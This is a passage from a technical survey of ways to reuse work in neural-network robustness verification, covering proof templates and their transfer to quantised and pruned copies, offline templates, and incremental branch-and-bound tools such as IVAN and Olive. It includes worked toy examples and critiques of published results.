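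If templates doubled the speed of everything except the solver, the whole verification would run 1.64 times as fast if the solver took 22% of the original time, and only 1.12 times as fast if it took 79%. Both percentages are upper limits, so the actual speed-ups could be higher. They also come from different networks than the ones in FastCert's evaluation.

The evaluation also uses a different incomplete verifier from the original tools. CoVerD calls GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly, but Das and colleagues replaced it with DeepZ or boxes. They measured their speed-ups with these replacements, so the effect of templates on CoVerD as its developers run it is still unmeasured. A direct test would add FastCert to CoVerD, with GPUPoly and the exact solver switched on, and measure the time to a final answer for each image.

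## Carrying templates over to quantised and pruned networks

Developers often compress a trained network before putting it on a phone or other small device. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Both change what the network computes, so a proof for the original network does not apply to the compressed copy. To compare ten compressed copies, a developer has to run every query on each one. Ugare (2025), in *Provably reliable machine learning systems*, still lists this repeated work among the reasons verification takes so much computation.

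FANC, the tool of Ugare and colleagues, makes templates once, on the original network, and adapts them to each copy. (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, and Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, address the same problem for complete verifiers.)

### What kind of compression FANC covers

Two of the three quantised formats, int8 and int16, store each weight as an integer q and recover it as s·q, with one scale s per layer. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, int8 gives s = 0.01, so a weight of 0.4567 becomes 0.46, and rounding changes no weight in that layer by more than 0.005. The steps in int16 are over 250 times finer. The third format, float16, is a 16-bit floating-point format that changes most weights by at most one part in 2,000.

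When the quantised copy runs, it converts its weights back to floating-point numbers and computes as usual, so DeepZ can treat it as an ordinary network with slightly different weights. Many deployed networks also compute with low-precision numbers, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) argues that verification has to account for this.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) derives the new zonotope rules needed for networks that round each neuron's output to a whole number of steps and cap it at the largest storable value. If a neuron's interval crosses a rounding threshold within the allowed range, the rule keeps the neuron's expression and adds a new noise symbol with a coefficient of half a step. Even a neuron that would be stable in an ordinary network can therefore add a generator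 and some imprecision. FANC's measurements don't include this effect.

### The distance between a network and its copy

Let N be the original network and N′ the copy. For an image x and a layer k, Ugare and colleagues measure the relative change in the layer's values:

δₖ(x) = ‖N₁:ₖ(x) − N′₁:ₖ(x)‖ / ‖N₁:ₖ(x)‖,

where ‖v‖ is the largest absolute value in the list v. The distance c is the largest δₖ(x) over all layers and over a fixed set of images. It takes very little time to compute, because it needs only ordinary runs of the two networks.

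A copy of the toy network has x₃ = 6x₁ + 5x₂, x₄ = 5x₁ − 6x₂ and the same output weights as the original. The image (0.05, 0.35) gives x₃ = 2 and x₄ = −1.5 in the original, and x₃ = 2.05 and x₄ = −1.85 in the copy. The largest change is 0.35 and the largest original value is 2, so δ = 0.175. After the ReLU, x₆ is 0 in both networks, so δ falls to 0.025, and at the scores it is 0.02. For this image alone, c would be 0.175.

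Ugare and colleagues propose c as a quick way to predict how much templates will speed up verification. If templates double the speed on a copy with c = 0.1, they will probably at least double it on another copy of the same network with a smaller c.

The forecast can be wrong because c describes single images, and other images in the region a query covers may shift further. The forecast also divides the shift by the largest value in the layer. If that value is 20, a shift of 1 in another neuron adds only 0.05 to δ but could push that neuron well outside a narrow template interval.

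### From the original to the copy, step by step

1. Make the templates on the original network, from noise on square tiles of the image.
2. Run the image x, as a single point, through the first k layers of the copy. Call the result y.
3. Widen every template so that it also contains a small box reaching d either side of y.
4. Push each widened template through the remaining layers of the copy, and discard those for which the proof fails.
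5. Run the queries on the copy and compare them with the surviving templates as usual.

In step 3, a template interval [a, b] for neuron j becomes

[min(a, yⱼ − d), max(b, yⱼ + d)].

Most of a template's intervals stay unchanged. Ugare and colleagues observed that query shapes on the quantised or pruned copy usually extend beyond a template at only a few neurons, and y hints at which ones. Computing y means running one image through a layer, which takes far less work than propagating a zonotope. Expanding the templates by trial and error would require a new proof after each attempt.

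The toy copy needs this step. The template is x₃ ∈ [0.5, 3.5] and x₄ ∈ [−2, 1]. The three queries from the earlier example now give the following boxes.

| Query | x₃ in the copy | x₄ in the copy | Inside the original template? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [1.5, 2.6] | [−2.4, −1.3] | no |
| Second | [1.05, 2.15] | [−1.25, −0.15] | yes |
| Third | [2.45, 3] | [−0.8, −0.25] | yes |

The original template does not contain the first query because x₄ can fall to −2.4. With d = 0.6, the small box around y = (2.05, −1.85) is x₃ ∈ [1.45, 2.65], x₄ ∈ [−2.45, −1.25]. The widened template is x₃ ∈ [0.5, 3.5], x₄ ∈ [−2.45, 1], which contains all three queries.

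The widened template is also valid. The ReLU turns every negative x₄ into 0, so x₆ still lies in [0, 1]. The lowest o₁ is still 2 and the highest o₂ is still 1.

Any d from 0.55 to just under 2.05 would work here. Below 0.55, the first query doesn't fit in the template. At 2.05, the template reaches x₃ = 0, where o₁ is 1 and ties with the highest o₂. In a real network the usable range is unknown, and Ugare and colleagues don't report the d they used, so anyone who reimplements the method has to tune it.

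Widening a template almost never makes it easier to prove, so widening helps only if the extra matches outweigh the loss of templates that become too large to prove.

### Why FANC proves every template again

A template that is valid for the original network may be invalid for the copy. Suppose pruning also removed the weight 2 from the toy network's first score, so that o₁ = 1 for every image. The widened template still contains points with x₄ = 1, where o₂ = 1 as well, so the first class no longer has the higher score everywhere in the template. If FANC skipped step 4, it would accept any query inside the template, including a false one that reaches such a point.

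With step 4, FANC discards the template and loses only time. All three queries have negative x₄, so FANC continues each one to the scores. There, o₂ = 0 is below o₁ = 1, so the ordinary proof succeeds.

Soundness therefore doesn't depend on how similar the networks are. The usual argument that a match is a proof uses only the result of step 4 for the copy's remaining layers, not c, d or the original network. A poor choice of d, or a copy that has changed too much, can still make FANC slow.

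Re-proving a template takes roughly as long as finishing one unmatched query, since both pass through the same L − k layers. Ignoring comparison time, m templates therefore save time on each copy when more than m queries match. With 16 templates and 729 patches, more than 2.2% of the queries must match.

By the same calculation, the method gives no net saving for ordinary noise on the whole image, where there is only one query per image. Proving a template again takes as much work as one match could save. Sharing the template among more copies doesn't help, because each copy needs its own proof. Ugare and colleagues also rule out this use, arguing that there are too many templates per query.

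### Results on quantised networks

Ugare and colleagues tested four networks, all trained for provable resistance to patches. The two fully connected networks each have seven layers of 200 neurons. The convolutional MNIST network has two convolutional and four fully connected layers, and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional and four fully connected layers. The templates are at layer 2 of the fully connected MNIST network and at layer 3 of the others.

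The quantisation test used 25 random images and five attacks: 2 × 2 patches, random pixel triples, central pixel triples and, for MNIST only, rotation and brightness. The results for patches follow.

| Network | Format | c | Templates still valid | Queries matched | Speed-up, template-making left out | End-to-end speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | float16 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 75% | 99% | 2.25 | 1.80 |
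| | int16 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 75% | 99% | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| | int8 | 0.038 | 78% | 91% | 2.63 | 1.91 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | float16 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 84% | 71% | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| | int16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 70% | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| | int8 | 0.116 | 85% | 68% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | float16 | 0.0023 | 54% | 88% | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| | int16 | 0.078 | 54% | 86% | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| | int8 | 0.23 | 28% | 54% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
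| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | float16 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% | 59% | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| | int16 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 48% | 53% | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| | int8 | 0.036 | 47% | 46% | 1.28 | 1.15 |

For the other attacks, each cell below gives the speed-up for float16, int16 and int8, again without the time to make templates.

| Network | Random triples | Central triples | Rotation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.03 / 3.28 / 3.93 | 2.63 / 2.23 / 1.57 | 2.40 / 2.03 / 1.76 | 4.13 / 3.25 / 2.80 |
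| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.72 / 1.72 / 1.61 | 1.53 / 1.52 / 1.43 | 1.28 / 1.32 / 1.43 | 2.51 / 2.00 / 1.51 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 1.75 / 1.00 | 1.51 / 1.75 / 1.14 | | |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.37 / 1.39 / 1.19 | 1.28 / 1.25 / 1.26 | | |

Templates match most often for brightness attacks, with match rates of 97% to 99% on both MNIST networks. Rotation is harder, with match rates of 86% to 95% on the fully connected network and only 41% to 54% on the convolutional one.

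The headline speed-up of "up to 4.1x" is the float16 brightness result on the fully connected MNIST network. It leaves out the 11.2 seconds per image that FANC spent making templates, which is longer than the 9.2 seconds it then spent on the queries. The end-to-end speed-up, which counts verifying the original network, making the templates and verifying one copy, is 2.27x in this case.

Across all networks, formats and attacks, the end-to-end speed-up ranges from 0.99 to 2.35. Ugare and colleagues give 1.1 to 2.27 in their text, but their table shows the wider range. The end-to-end speed-up increases with more copies because the time taken to make the templates is spread over more runs.

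Templates also speed up verification on the original network, so part of the end-to-end gain does not come from transfer. For patches on the fully connected MNIST network, plain DeepZ took about 32 seconds per image on the original, while FANC took about 22.5 seconds, including the time to make templates. The study did not test the alternative to transfer, which is to make fresh templates on each copy. If fresh templates worked as well on the copy as on the original, they would also take about 22.5 seconds. Transferred templates took 13.7 seconds on the float16 copy, a clear advantage. On the int8 copy of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the same estimate gives about 70 seconds for fresh templates, compared with 69 for transferred ones, so transfer saves almost no time.

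On the fully connected MNIST network, the speed-up for random triples rises from 3.03 to 3.93 as the format gets coarser, even though the match rate falls from 99% to 98%. A higher match rate can't explain the increase, so differences of this size in the published speed-ups may be due to timing.

On the int8 copy of the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, FANC matched 64% of its random triples at layer 3 of seven. That should save about a third of the time before overheads, but the published times with and without templates are both 70.31 seconds. For the same copy, c is 0.23 in the results table and 1.92 in the text. Either value makes it the most heavily altered of the quantised copies, but the two are too far apart to be useful as a threshold. The c of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ for float16 on MNIST also looks too small, because rounding to float16 can change a weight by one part in 2,000.

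The convolutional CIFAR-10 network has one template per image, and about 48% of these were valid on the float16 copy. Yet 59% of patches and 69% of random triples matched. Rates above 48% would be impossible if every image contributed the same number of queries. One possible reason is that FANC stops processing an image at its first failed query, so images without a valid template may have contributed fewer queries.

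### Results on pruned networks

For the pruning test, Ugare and colleagues removed the smallest 10% of weights in each fully connected layer, then another 10%, and so on up to 90%. They did not prune the convolutional layers. They verified all 2 × 2 patches on ten images for the original network and each of the nine pruned copies. The speed-ups again exclude the time spent making templates, except in the last row.

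| Weights removed | Fully connected, MNIST (c) | Convolutional, MNIST (c) | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 (c) | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.72 (0.003) | 1.49 (0.0005) | 1.83 (0.0008) | 1.40 |
| 30% | 2.75 (0.027) | 1.53 (0.009) | 1.71 (0.004) | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.77 (0.069) | 1.51 (0.039) | 1.55 (0.015) | 1.44 |
| 60% | 2.78 (0.10) | 1.49 (0.086) | 1.46 (0.016) | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 (0.16) | 1.48 (0.16) | 1.40 (0.041) | 1.41 |
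| 80% | 0.97 (0.27) | 1.36 (0.27) | 1.27 (0.078) | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 (0.62) | 0.97 (0.47) | 1.16 (0.30) | 1.31 |
| All ten networks, end-to-end | 1.73 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.36 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, the speed-up stays near 2.8 up to 60% pruning, then falls to about 1.1. FANC's time per image rises from 10.6 to 26.3 seconds, while plain DeepZ needs 28.6. Ugare and colleagues don't give match rates for the pruned copies, so it is unclear whether the templates became invalid or the queries stopped fitting inside them. Either can happen suddenly even when the network changes gradually, because a template becomes invalid if one corner crosses the class boundary, and a query stops fitting if one neuron falls outside the template.

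The last three copies gain almost nothing but still count towards the end-to-end figure of 1.73, which would be about 2.4 without them. A user could avoid most of this loss by first trying a few hundred queries on each copy, as FastCert does for a single network.

These results also test how well c predicts the speed-up. At 70% pruning both MNIST networks have c = 0.16, but one has lost nearly all its speed-up and the other none, so a threshold for c can't carry over from one network to another. Within one network c is a better predictor, but still a rough one. On the fully connected MNIST network it rises more than thirtyfold between 10% and 60% pruning with no effect on the speed-up. Ugare and colleagues therefore greatly overstate the relationship when they call the speed-up "inversely proportional" to c.

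The results on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network are steady because its templates sit at a convolutional layer and pruning changed only the fully connected layers after it. Every query therefore has the same shape at the template layer as in the original network, and pruning can affect the templates only by making them invalid.

The slow decline on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network is partly due to a faster baseline. Between the original and the 90% copy, plain DeepZ's time falls from 81 to 49 seconds per image, while FANC's stays between 41 and 45. FANC's time would also have fallen if templates had kept saving the same share of the work, so some of their benefit has been lost.

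### How much widening and tiles contribute

When Ugare and colleagues used the original templates without widening them, the average speed-up fell from 1.5 to 1.26, and the share of time saved fell from about 33% to 21%. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 30% of weights removed, the speed-up was about 1.4 without widening and 1.7 with it.

They also compared FANC's tiles with the single whole-image template of Sprecher and colleagues, keeping the widening step for both. FANC uses tiles because a set of sixteen templates may lose several on the copy and still cover most queries, whereas no query can match if an image's only template fails. This would explain why 99% of patches match on the float16 copy of the fully connected MNIST network, although a quarter of its templates fail.

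The benefit is largest for that network at int8.

| Attack | Matched, one template | Matched, tiles | Gain in speed from tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random triples | 73% | 98% | 1.64 |
| Central triples | 84% | 94% | 1.31 |
| Patches | 74% | 91% | 1.35 |
| Rotation | 69% | 86% | 1.10 |
| Brightness | 99% | 99% | 1.00 |

The average gain over the four networks (only the two MNIST ones for rotation and brightness) ranges from 1.04 for patches at float16 to 1.27 for random triples at int8. If tiles helped only as insurance, they should always help more on heavily altered copies. The gain for random triples does rise from 1.11 at float16 to 1.27 at int8, but the gain for rotation falls from 1.18 to 1.05. The comparison also leaves out the time to make the templates, and including it could erase gains of a few per cent.

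### Copies that are no longer provably robust

Templates can't help if compression destroys the robustness that they are meant to prove. In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) measured this loss under whole-image noise. For a convolutional MNIST network trained with SABR, a certified training method, the verifier could prove robustness to noise of 0.3 on 93.4% of test images. On the int8 copy this fell to 15.2%, although it still classified 88% of unaltered images correctly. Removing the smallest 70% of weights in each layer instead reduced the proven share to 80.4%.

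The CACTUS training method prepares a network for compression. For pruning, each training step also computes the loss on a pruned copy of the network. For quantisation, it also computes the loss under the worst small change to the weights that it can find. The score of a network prepared for quantisation fell from 92.9% to 92.0% when quantised to int8, and that of a network prepared for pruning fell from 93.2% to 90.3% when 70% pruned.

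The SABR network dropped to 74.3% even at float16, a surprisingly large loss for such a small change in the weights. FANC's float16 copies behaved almost like the originals, so the two studies may have quantised their networks differently. FANC's networks were also trained for patches, which suits both the queries and the templates. In 2026, Das and colleagues found large differences between training methods but did not test compressed copies, so it is unknown how well templates transfer to compressed copies of networks trained in other ways. Networks trained with CACTUS would be promising candidates, because the training penalises compressed copies that are hard to verify. For any other network, a user can run plain DeepZ on the copy with a small sample of queries, to check that enough queries are still provable before transferring templates.

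## Building templates from training images for images not yet seen

Noise of a fixed size ε on the whole image gives only one query per image, so a template made for just that image would have no further queries to match. In the appendix to their paper, Fischer and colleagues instead try making templates once, from training images, and then using them on new images.

Write I(x) for the noise region around an image x. The aim is to choose T₁, …, Tₘ at layer k so as to

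maximise the probability that hₖ(I(x)) ⊆ Tᵢ for at least one i, where x is a new image and every Tᵢ is valid.

The new images are unknown in advance, so the training set has to represent them. In the cost formula, r is now the total number of images the verifier will check with these templates.

Each template proves a single class, so the verifier first runs the new image through the network to find its class y, then compares the image's shape only with the templates for y. The argument that a match is a proof does not depend on which image a template came from, so it also holds for templates made from other images.

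### Why one training image is not enough

The noise regions of two different images practically never nest at the input, because they are boxes of the same size with different centres, and they rarely overlap. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour as the largest difference in any pixel. The closest pair differed by 0.33, whereas two regions with ε = 0.05 share a point only if their images differ by at most 0.1.

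Similar images get closer together at the hidden layers, but their shapes there may still be about the same size, in which case neither contains the other. A template for unseen images usually has to be larger than the shape of any one training image, so Fischer and colleagues join several shapes.

Joining different images can make additional neurons unstable, a problem that patches don't have. A neuron can easily be always on for one image and always off for another, and it is then unstable in any template that covers both. These neurons are in addition to the unstable ones that Das and colleagues count for each query.

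### From training shapes to templates

The procedure for one class and one template layer k runs as follows.

1. **Collect.** Run the ordinary verifier on the noise regions of training images. Keep the layer-k shapes of the regions it can prove.
2. **Cluster.** Group the shapes according to how well the verifier can prove the box around them, and not by distance alone.
3. **Join.** Enclose each cluster in one region.
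4. **Prove.** Check with an exact solver that the remaining layers give the right class throughout that region.
5. **Merge.** Join clusters with each other for as long as the result still verifies.
6. **Select.** Keep the m largest templates, since every new image has to be compared with them.
7. **Expand.** Widen each one by a small step, prove it again, and repeat until a proof fails.

The exact solver in step 4 uses mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. Take an unstable neuron whose input z lies in [l, u] and whose output is v. The solver adds a variable a that is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

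v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force v = z when a = 1 and v = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. The solver then looks for a point in the template at which another class scores at least as high as y. If no such point exists, the template is valid. The worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, but the solver only handles the layers after k.

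Expanding a template can require many of these proofs. In the toy network, the first class wins if x₄ < 1 + 2·max(x₃, 0). Noise of 0.05 around the image (0.15, 0.05) gives box A, where x₃ ∈ [0.5, 1.5] and x₄ ∈ [0, 1]. A stays valid until it is 5/3 times as wide, so ten successive expansions of 5% succeed and the eleventh fails.

### Cutting off a counterexample

A joined region can fail even when every shape in it is safe. A second training image, (0.85, 0.35), has box B, with x₃ ∈ [5.5, 6.5] and x₄ ∈ [2, 3]. The smallest box around A and B is x₃ ∈ [0.5, 6.5], x₄ ∈ [0, 3]. At its corner (0.5, 3), the scores are o₁ = 2 and o₂ = 3, so the box isn't a valid template.

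Shrinking the box about its centre to about 87% of its width would make it valid, but the smaller box would contain neither A nor B. Fischer and colleagues instead cut off the part around the counterexample. They place a hyperplane at a right angle across the line from the region's centre to the counterexample, and keep only the side that contains the centre. If the solver finds another counterexample in the remaining region, they can cut again.

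In the example, the centre is (3.5, 1.5), and the line from there to the counterexample has the direction (−3, 1.5), or (−2, 1) after scaling. The cut therefore has the form

−2x₃ + x₄ ≤ t.

The left side equals 2 at the counterexample, at most 0 in A, and at most −8 in B. A point in the joined box is safe exactly when the left side is less than 1, so any t that is at least 0 and less than 1 gives a valid template that still contains both training shapes. One cut is enough here because it is parallel to the class boundary. A real boundary curves in a hundred dimensions, so a template may need many cuts, and some of them may remove parts of the training shapes.

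The counterexample is a point at layer k and may not correspond to any image. In the toy network, for example, (0.5, 3) would require a negative pixel value. So a failed template is not evidence that the network can be attacked.

### Comparing a query with a cut template

The published results call a box with cuts a star. Checking whether a zonotope fits inside one is still simple, because each cut is a single linear constraint. The zonotope a + Ae lies in the half-space n·x ≤ t exactly when

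n·a + |n·A₁| + … + |n·A_q| ≤ t,

where A₁, …, A_q are the columns of A. The left side is the largest value that n·x takes on the zonotope, computed in the same way as the upper end of a neuron's interval. A query matches if it passes this test for every cut and also fits inside the box.

A new image, (0.3, 0.1), with the same noise has hidden neurons x₃ = 2 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ and x₄ = 1 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂. Their intervals are [1.5, 2.5] and [0.5, 1.5], so the image's shape fits inside the joined box. For the cut with t = 0.5, the test gives −3 + 0.25 + 0.75 = −2, which is below 0.5. The query therefore matches, although its shape is not contained in A, B or the expanded version of A.

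Checking a cut takes more work than checking another box. For a layer of 100 neurons, another box adds 200 comparisons. A cut needs the product of n with every column of A, which takes at least 78,400 multiplications for whole-image noise on MNIST because that starts with 784 noise symbols. About a hundred cuts take as much arithmetic as another layer of the network. Testing the box first avoids this work for queries that don't fit in the box.

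### Sixty per cent matched, a sixth of the time saved

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.05, up to 60.6% of the test regions matched an expanded box. Total verification time fell from 292 seconds to about 241, a speed-up of 1.21 times. Stars matched up to 65.2% of the regions but were slightly slower than boxes.

The boxes reduced verification time by about 17.5%. With a match rate of 60.6%, each match saved about 29% of the time for a full proof, after subtracting the time for comparisons.

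| Layer at which every match occurs | Share of a proof each match saves | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.94 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 40% | 1.32 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.14 |

The measured speed-up of 1.21 falls between the last two rows. We would expect this if different images become similar enough to share a template only in the later layers, when most of the work is already done. Matches at layer 2 could also give this speed-up if the first layer is slow or the comparisons take a noticeable share of the time, so we can't tell from the speed-up alone which explanation is right.

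Better templates could not increase the speed-up much. Even if every image matched and each match still saved 29% of the proof time, verification would be only 1.4 times as fast. The same calculation explains the result for stars. Their extra 4.6 percentage points of matches save about 1.3% of the baseline time, or roughly 4 seconds. Judging by the number of multiplications, testing about seven cuts per image would cancel that saving.

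### The time to make the templates

The 241 seconds exclude the time spent making the templates, which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen put at several hours. The templates save 51 seconds per run over the test images, so it takes about 70 such runs to make up for each hour spent making them.

The 292 seconds for verification without templates almost certainly cover all 10,000 MNIST test images. That would be 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 38 to 48 milliseconds on a larger network for the geometric queries in the earlier timing experiments, which also let nearly every pixel vary. If so, the templates save 5 milliseconds per image, and it takes about 700,000 new images to recover each hour spent making them. With two hours of preparation, the break-even point is 1.4 million images, twenty times as many as MNIST contains.

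The first step alone takes more time than the templates save on one test set. Proving 2,000 training regions at 29 milliseconds each takes 58 seconds, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen say the method uses several thousand. The exact proofs probably take most of the remaining time. On another five-layer MNIST network of the same size, the exact verifier they compare against, MIPVerify, needed about seven minutes per image at ε = 0.03. A template proof should be quicker because it starts at layer k, but merging and expanding require many such proofs.

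Offline templates could still suit a system that verifies each of the millions of images it receives. The network would have to stay fixed, because retraining it would mean proving every template again. The new images would also have to resemble the training set, as the MNIST test images do.

Using the templates for other perturbations too could make up sooner for the time spent building them. Their validity depends only on the class and the remaining layers, so patch queries could match them as well. But for patches, templates made separately for each image already match most queries on favourable networks and take little time to make, so offline templates would have to do better to be worth keeping.

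### Joining the new images themselves

The closest later work across images is BaVerLy, a verifier by Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen. It takes the images the user wants to verify and proves small groups of them together, without making templates in advance.

BaVerLy runs each image through the network and records which neurons are active. It groups images of the same class whose activation patterns differ at the fewest neurons, because every difference would become an unstable neuron in a joint proof. It then bounds each image's region separately up to some layer and uses an exact solver on the whole group for the remaining layers.

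The solver works on the union of the boxes, without the space between them. For k boxes it adds k variables I₁, …, I_k, each 0 or 1, that must add up to 1. If box i gives a neuron the interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] after the ReLU, the neuron's value y has to satisfy

y ≥ lᵢ·Iᵢ and y ≤ uᵢ·Iᵢ + M(1 − Iᵢ) for every i,

where M is the largest of the upper bounds. Only the box with Iᵢ = 1 restricts the value. The union of A and B in the toy network leaves out the corner (0.5, 3), so it verifies without any cut. It also leaves out the shape of the new image (0.3, 0.1). A union wastes nothing on a known set of images, but as a template it would rarely match an unseen one.

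When the solver finds a counterexample, the variable that equals 1 identifies the image responsible. BaVerLy verifies that image separately and continues with the others. The separated images tended to be ones on which the network's top score had only a small lead. Such images probably also account for many of the failed matches with offline templates, since their shapes lie close to another class.

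On sets of 100 images of one class, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one with MIPVerify. The largest gain came on a five-layer network, where the time for the digit 1 fell from 23.6 hours to 5.8. For the digit 2 on the same network, the time fell only from 8.8 hours to 5.7, and fewer of those images were robust. On the first 100 test images, which include all ten classes, the speed-up ranged from 1.4 to 2.6.

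Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compare these figures with the 1.21 for offline templates, but the baselines are very different, because BaVerLy speeds up an exact verifier that takes minutes per image, while the templates speed up DeepZ, which takes milliseconds. BaVerLy is slower than DeepZ but determines whether each image is robust. On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it proved 69 of the 88 correctly classified images robust and showed that the other 19 were not. DeepZ proved 56 robust, and templates built on DeepZ would leave most or all of the remaining 13 robust images unproved.

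## Choosing between templates and other ways of reusing a verifier's work

Templates suit workloads with many queries about one image, most of which an incomplete verifier can prove in a single pass through the network. But a developer may change the network, ask about a smaller region, or need an exact answer to a query that DeepZ can't settle. A verifier can reuse earlier work in each of these cases too, but it stores something other than a region at a hidden layer.

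### Why templates do little for a complete verifier

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier starts with an incomplete analysis of the whole query. If the proof fails, the analysis returns a possible counterexample, and the verifier runs the network on it to see whether it is real. If it isn't, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the query into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so this neuron no longer adds imprecision. The verifier analyses both cases and splits again wherever it still has no answer.

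The cases form a tree. Splitting n neurons in every possible way would give 2ⁿ cases, so the running time depends mainly on how many analyses the verifier runs.

A template can only shorten an analysis that would probably have succeeded anyway, since a query that the incomplete analysis can't prove will almost never match. For such a query, the verifier still has to build the tree. A failed match also doesn't provide a counterexample, which a complete verifier must find if the property is false.

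The incomplete verifier is therefore worth running on a sample of queries first. If it settles nearly all of them, templates may help. If a few hard queries take most of the time, the methods in the next two sections are more promising.

### When the network changes: reusing the search tree

IVAN, which Ugare and colleagues published a year after FANC, reuses the tree of splits from verifying the original network to verify an updated network with the same architecture. In their worked example, verifying a network with four ReLUs takes nine analyses. Four are at internal nodes of the tree, where the analysis failed and the verifier split a neuron, and five are at leaves, where it succeeded. Verifying the updated network from scratch takes another nine. IVAN reduces that second number in two ways.

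- **Reuse.** IVAN starts at the five leaves and skips the four analyses that failed last time.
- **Reorder.** IVAN scores each old split by how much it raised the lower bound on the property, taking the smaller of the improvements in the two cases. It then favours the neurons with the best average scores.

Each method alone needs five analyses in the example. To combine them, IVAN takes the old tree, removes the splits that achieved little, and keeps only one of the two branches below each removed split. The resulting tree has three leaves, and three analyses are enough.

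The result is sound however much the network has changed, because the leaves of any such tree cover all the cases. If the analysis fails at a leaf, IVAN splits that leaf further, so the method is also complete, though a poor tree makes it slower.

When only the last layer changes, Ugare and colleagues calculate how large the change can be with the old tree still working. If E is the change in the weights and v the values entering the layer, the property's score shifts by at most ‖C‖·‖E‖·‖v‖, where C holds the weights that the property gives to the outputs. The old tree still works if this shift is smaller than the margin by which the analysis succeeded.

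On five image classifiers, IVAN was 1.87 to 4.43 times as fast as branch and bound from scratch after int16 quantisation, and 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast after int8. The published geometric mean is 2.4, although the ten individual speed-ups give about 2.2. On ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the speed-ups were 9.5 and 3.1. These figures exclude the time to verify the original network. If both networks take equally long from scratch, a speed-up of 2.4 on the second makes verifying the pair only 1.4 times as fast.

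Most of IVAN's speedup comes from hard queries. In one case, pruning cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. On easy queries, storing the tree made IVAN slightly slower than the baseline.

IVAN also loses its advantage if the weights change too much. Ugare and colleagues tested this by randomly changing every weight. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as the baseline on all five networks. With changes of 10%, it was slower than the baseline on four of them and took nearly twice as long on one.

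### Looking for counterexamples first

IVAN does not try to visit the most suspicious leaves first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (2025), add such an order in a tool called Olive. (They call the stored tree a "template", but it has nothing to do with regions at a hidden layer.)

Olive ranks leaves by depth and by the lower bound from the old analysis. A deep leaf has few unstable neurons left to make the analysis imprecise, so any counterexample found there is more likely to be real. A low bound means the property came close to failing. The greedy version of Olive always picks the deepest leaf and uses the bound to break ties. The balanced version sometimes tries less promising leaves, in case the old tree is misleading.

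This ordering helps when the property is false, because the verifier can stop at the first real counterexample. When the property is true, the verifier must prove every leaf in any order, and Olive was about as fast as IVAN.

Zhang and colleagues tested 1,445 queries on 15 pruned or quantised networks. The median speed-up over plain branch and bound was 2.8 for the greedy version and 1.9 for IVAN. On one pruned MNIST network, greedy Olive reached 34.9 and IVAN 2.3. (Two of the 15 rows of results are identical for all three incremental methods, which is probably a copying error.)

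The averages don't show that IVAN solved more of the hard queries than Olive. Within the 1,000-second limit, IVAN solved 105 queries that plain branch and bound could not, while the two versions of Olive solved 78 and 85. Olive is still the better choice if the updated network has probably lost its robustness, but IVAN may finish more of the hardest queries.

Differential verification is another option. *Revisiting Differential Verification* describes a method that analyses the differences between two networks to prove that a pruned network behaves like the original. If both give the same class throughout a region, a robustness proof for the original on that region also holds for the pruned network.

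### When the region or the property changes: keeping conflicts

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network fixed and reuses conflicts that branch and bound found in earlier queries. A conflict is a combination of neuron states that no counterexample can have. In the toy network from earlier sections, for example, the second class can't win when x₄ is negative, because then o₂ is 0 and o₁ is at least 1. Once the verifier has recorded this conflict, it can skip every case in which x₄ is negative.

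Most conflicts hold only for a particular region. Let X be the input region of a query and Y the set of forbidden outputs. Conflicts from query 1 remain valid for query 2 if both concern the same network and

X₂ ⊆ X₁ and Y₂ ⊆ Y₁.

Query 2 is then called a refinement of query 1. A combination excluded for query 1 can also be excluded for query 2, because any counterexample to query 2 with that combination would also be a counterexample to query 1, which has none with that combination.

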